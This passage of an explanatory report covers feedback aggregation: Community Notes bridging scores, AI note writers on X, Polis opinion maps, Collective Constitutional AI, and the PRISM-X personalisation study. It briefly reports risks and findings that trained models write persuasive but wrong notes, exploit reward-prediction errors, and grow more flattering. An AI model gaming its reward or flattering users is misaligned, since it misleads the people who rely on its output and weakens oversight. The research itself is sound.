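Here the reward depends on approval from both sides, whereas in ordinary RLHF a note can earn a high reward by pleasing a large majority, even if it annoys everyone else. People would still rate every finished note and decide which ones X shows.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, because raters judge helpfulness and may miss errors. It could also learn to write every note in the same bland, inoffensive style, and they suggest adding a reward for novelty to counter this. Omitting an axis of disagreement from the rating model would matter more here than in selecting human notes, because training would optimise the text to please both sides of the one divide that the rating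 model includes.

X began letting AI accounts submit notes in July 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer over three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The writer was a pipeline of prompts, searches and quality filters, so the trial did not test the training method that Li and colleagues had proposed.

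Raters gave the AI notes higher scores than the human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated advantage was about 0.10 among raters in the middle and on the left of the axis, and only 0.01 among those on the right. X nevertheless showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average note term of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

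Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by X's team, describes the interface for AI accounts and an AI writer called Community Writer.

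Since February 2026, X has also offered Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system writes a first draft. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that the system then revises the note as ratings and suggestions arrive. Using the same feedback to train a model to maximise a predicted note term is riskier than using it to improve one note at a time, because the model could learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

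*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses "reinforcement learning from community feedback" in a second sense, to mean training on which scientific papers receive more citations. This signal does not require agreement between opposing groups.

### How Polis draws its map

Polis supplied some of the voting data that Blair and colleagues used. Its participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. Each person sees only some of the statements, so the table of votes is mostly empty. In 2021, Christopher Small and colleagues described how Polis turns this table into a map.

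1. It codes agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes vary most.
3. It places each person on these two axes, and moves people who cast few votes outwards, because the filled-in averages would otherwise pull them towards the centre.
4. It divides the people into between two and five groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation.

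This is a low-rank model that approximates each vote as the statement's average plus a term computed from two numbers for the person and two for the statement. People's positions on the map depend only on their votes, so two people who word their opinions differently can still be close together. A statement that everyone supports has no effect on the map because it does not separate anyone.

Polis uses the groups to look for statements with support across the whole population. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

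(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups. Applied to the ratings in the Community Notes example, the one-sided case scores 10/11 × 1/3 = 0.30 and the balanced case scores 5/7 × 5/7 = 0.51. Polis therefore also ranks the balanced one higher, despite its lower overall approval.

Two dimensions capture more of the variation in votes in some discussions than in others. In the American policy answers that Lauderdale and colleagues studied, two dimensions accounted for 24% of the variation. If the votes in a discussion had the same structure, the map would leave out about three quarters of their variation. If 1,000 people voted at random on 100 statements, the best two dimensions would still account for about 3%.

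Missing votes make this share hard to interpret. Suppose a single axis accounts for 14% of the variation in each of 100 statements. If everyone votes on everything, the map's first dimension keeps about 15% of the total. If each person votes on a random fifth of the statements and Polis fills in the rest with averages, the share falls to about 4%, although nobody's opinions have changed. Replacing a missing vote with an average removes its link to the person's other votes. A low share could therefore mean that people's opinions are idiosyncratic or that they voted on too few statements.

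The groups need similar caution, because the method always finds at least two, even when opinions form one continuous cloud.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to help write the principles for a language model. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, what rules an AI system should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

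Polis found two opinion groups, but most statements with many votes had broad support in both. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements. From the rest, they kept the statements with high agreement across the groups and rewrote them as a "constitution". They left out statements that divided the groups, such as one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

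Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. They also reflected similar political opinions, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

These results show that a company can turn public votes into a working set of principles, but not that the two-dimensional map was necessary. Both groups supported most of the statements, so choosing those with the highest overall approval might have produced nearly the same constitution. The developers would have needed to train a third model on principles chosen that way to find out. The map probably helped mainly by excluding the few statements that only one group liked.

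### Personalised models and real users

Community Notes and Polis use shared structure to find what different people will accept, whereas a personalised model uses it to give different people different answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation with 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which.

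- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the base model after training on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The personalised model had the same kind of training, but also learned a short list of numbers for each person, which it received before every prompt.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that read a description of the person, based on demographic details alone or with a summary of their earlier answers and conversations.

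Like the reward models built from basis rewards, the personalised model describes each person by weights on a few components that everyone shares.

Participants held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about a controversial issue and one about their emotional wellbeing. They first chose among single responses to the same prompt, then talked with all four models and rated them from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

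| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with base model | Weekly price compared with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The personalised model still scored 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. However, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversations.

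Even this small lead may not come from tailoring answers to the individual, because the two models also had different training objectives. As in PReF's study with volunteers, nobody received answers tailored to somebody else for comparison. Kirk and colleagues could also have run the personalised model with and without each person's numbers, since it includes a set of numbers for unknown users.

Length partly explains the preference for both trained models over the base model. Their first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. A 49-character difference alone would raise the odds by about 25%, whereas the actual increases were 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalised one. After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the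 base model on all the main measures.

Training also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and people gave higher ratings for both traits. If nearly everyone likes a little flattery in a short conversation, one pooled score will capture that preference. But people may not prefer it after months of use, and the experiment lasted less than an hour on average.

Individual training may have added so little because people mostly want the same things from an AI system. PRISM may also contain too few judgments per person to learn how people differ, particularly as its responses were limited to about 50 words. Another explanation, suggested by Kirk and colleagues, is that the pooled model already gives different answers to people who ask about different subjects. Changes in taste over the two years seem a less likely cause, since 92% of participants said the preferences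 they had written in 2023 still applied.

The poor result for prompting applies mainly to small models. Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts, and they note that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. The prompted responses were also the shortest, at 262 characters, and most of their disadvantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

### Where simulated users differ

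Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details, values and written preferences. In one version it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other it also held the conversations itself.

The models' average scores from real and simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. But there were only four models, and the trained ones clearly beat the others. When the simulated users judged the real conversations, they ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. This reversed the real users' ranking on the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

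The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from conversations it had generated, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulated population can therefore match the average while getting most individuals' preferences wrong.

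Some of the simulated choices had little to do with the answers. In the version where GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, although the order was random. Real users ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time.

The simulated users also favoured general policy questions, such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users' messages were more polished and more flattering, and they resembled each other far more than real people's messages did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. A benchmark built from such users would make a few shared dimensions look more adequate than they are, because the data would lack much of the variety that a low-dimensional model has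 to capture.
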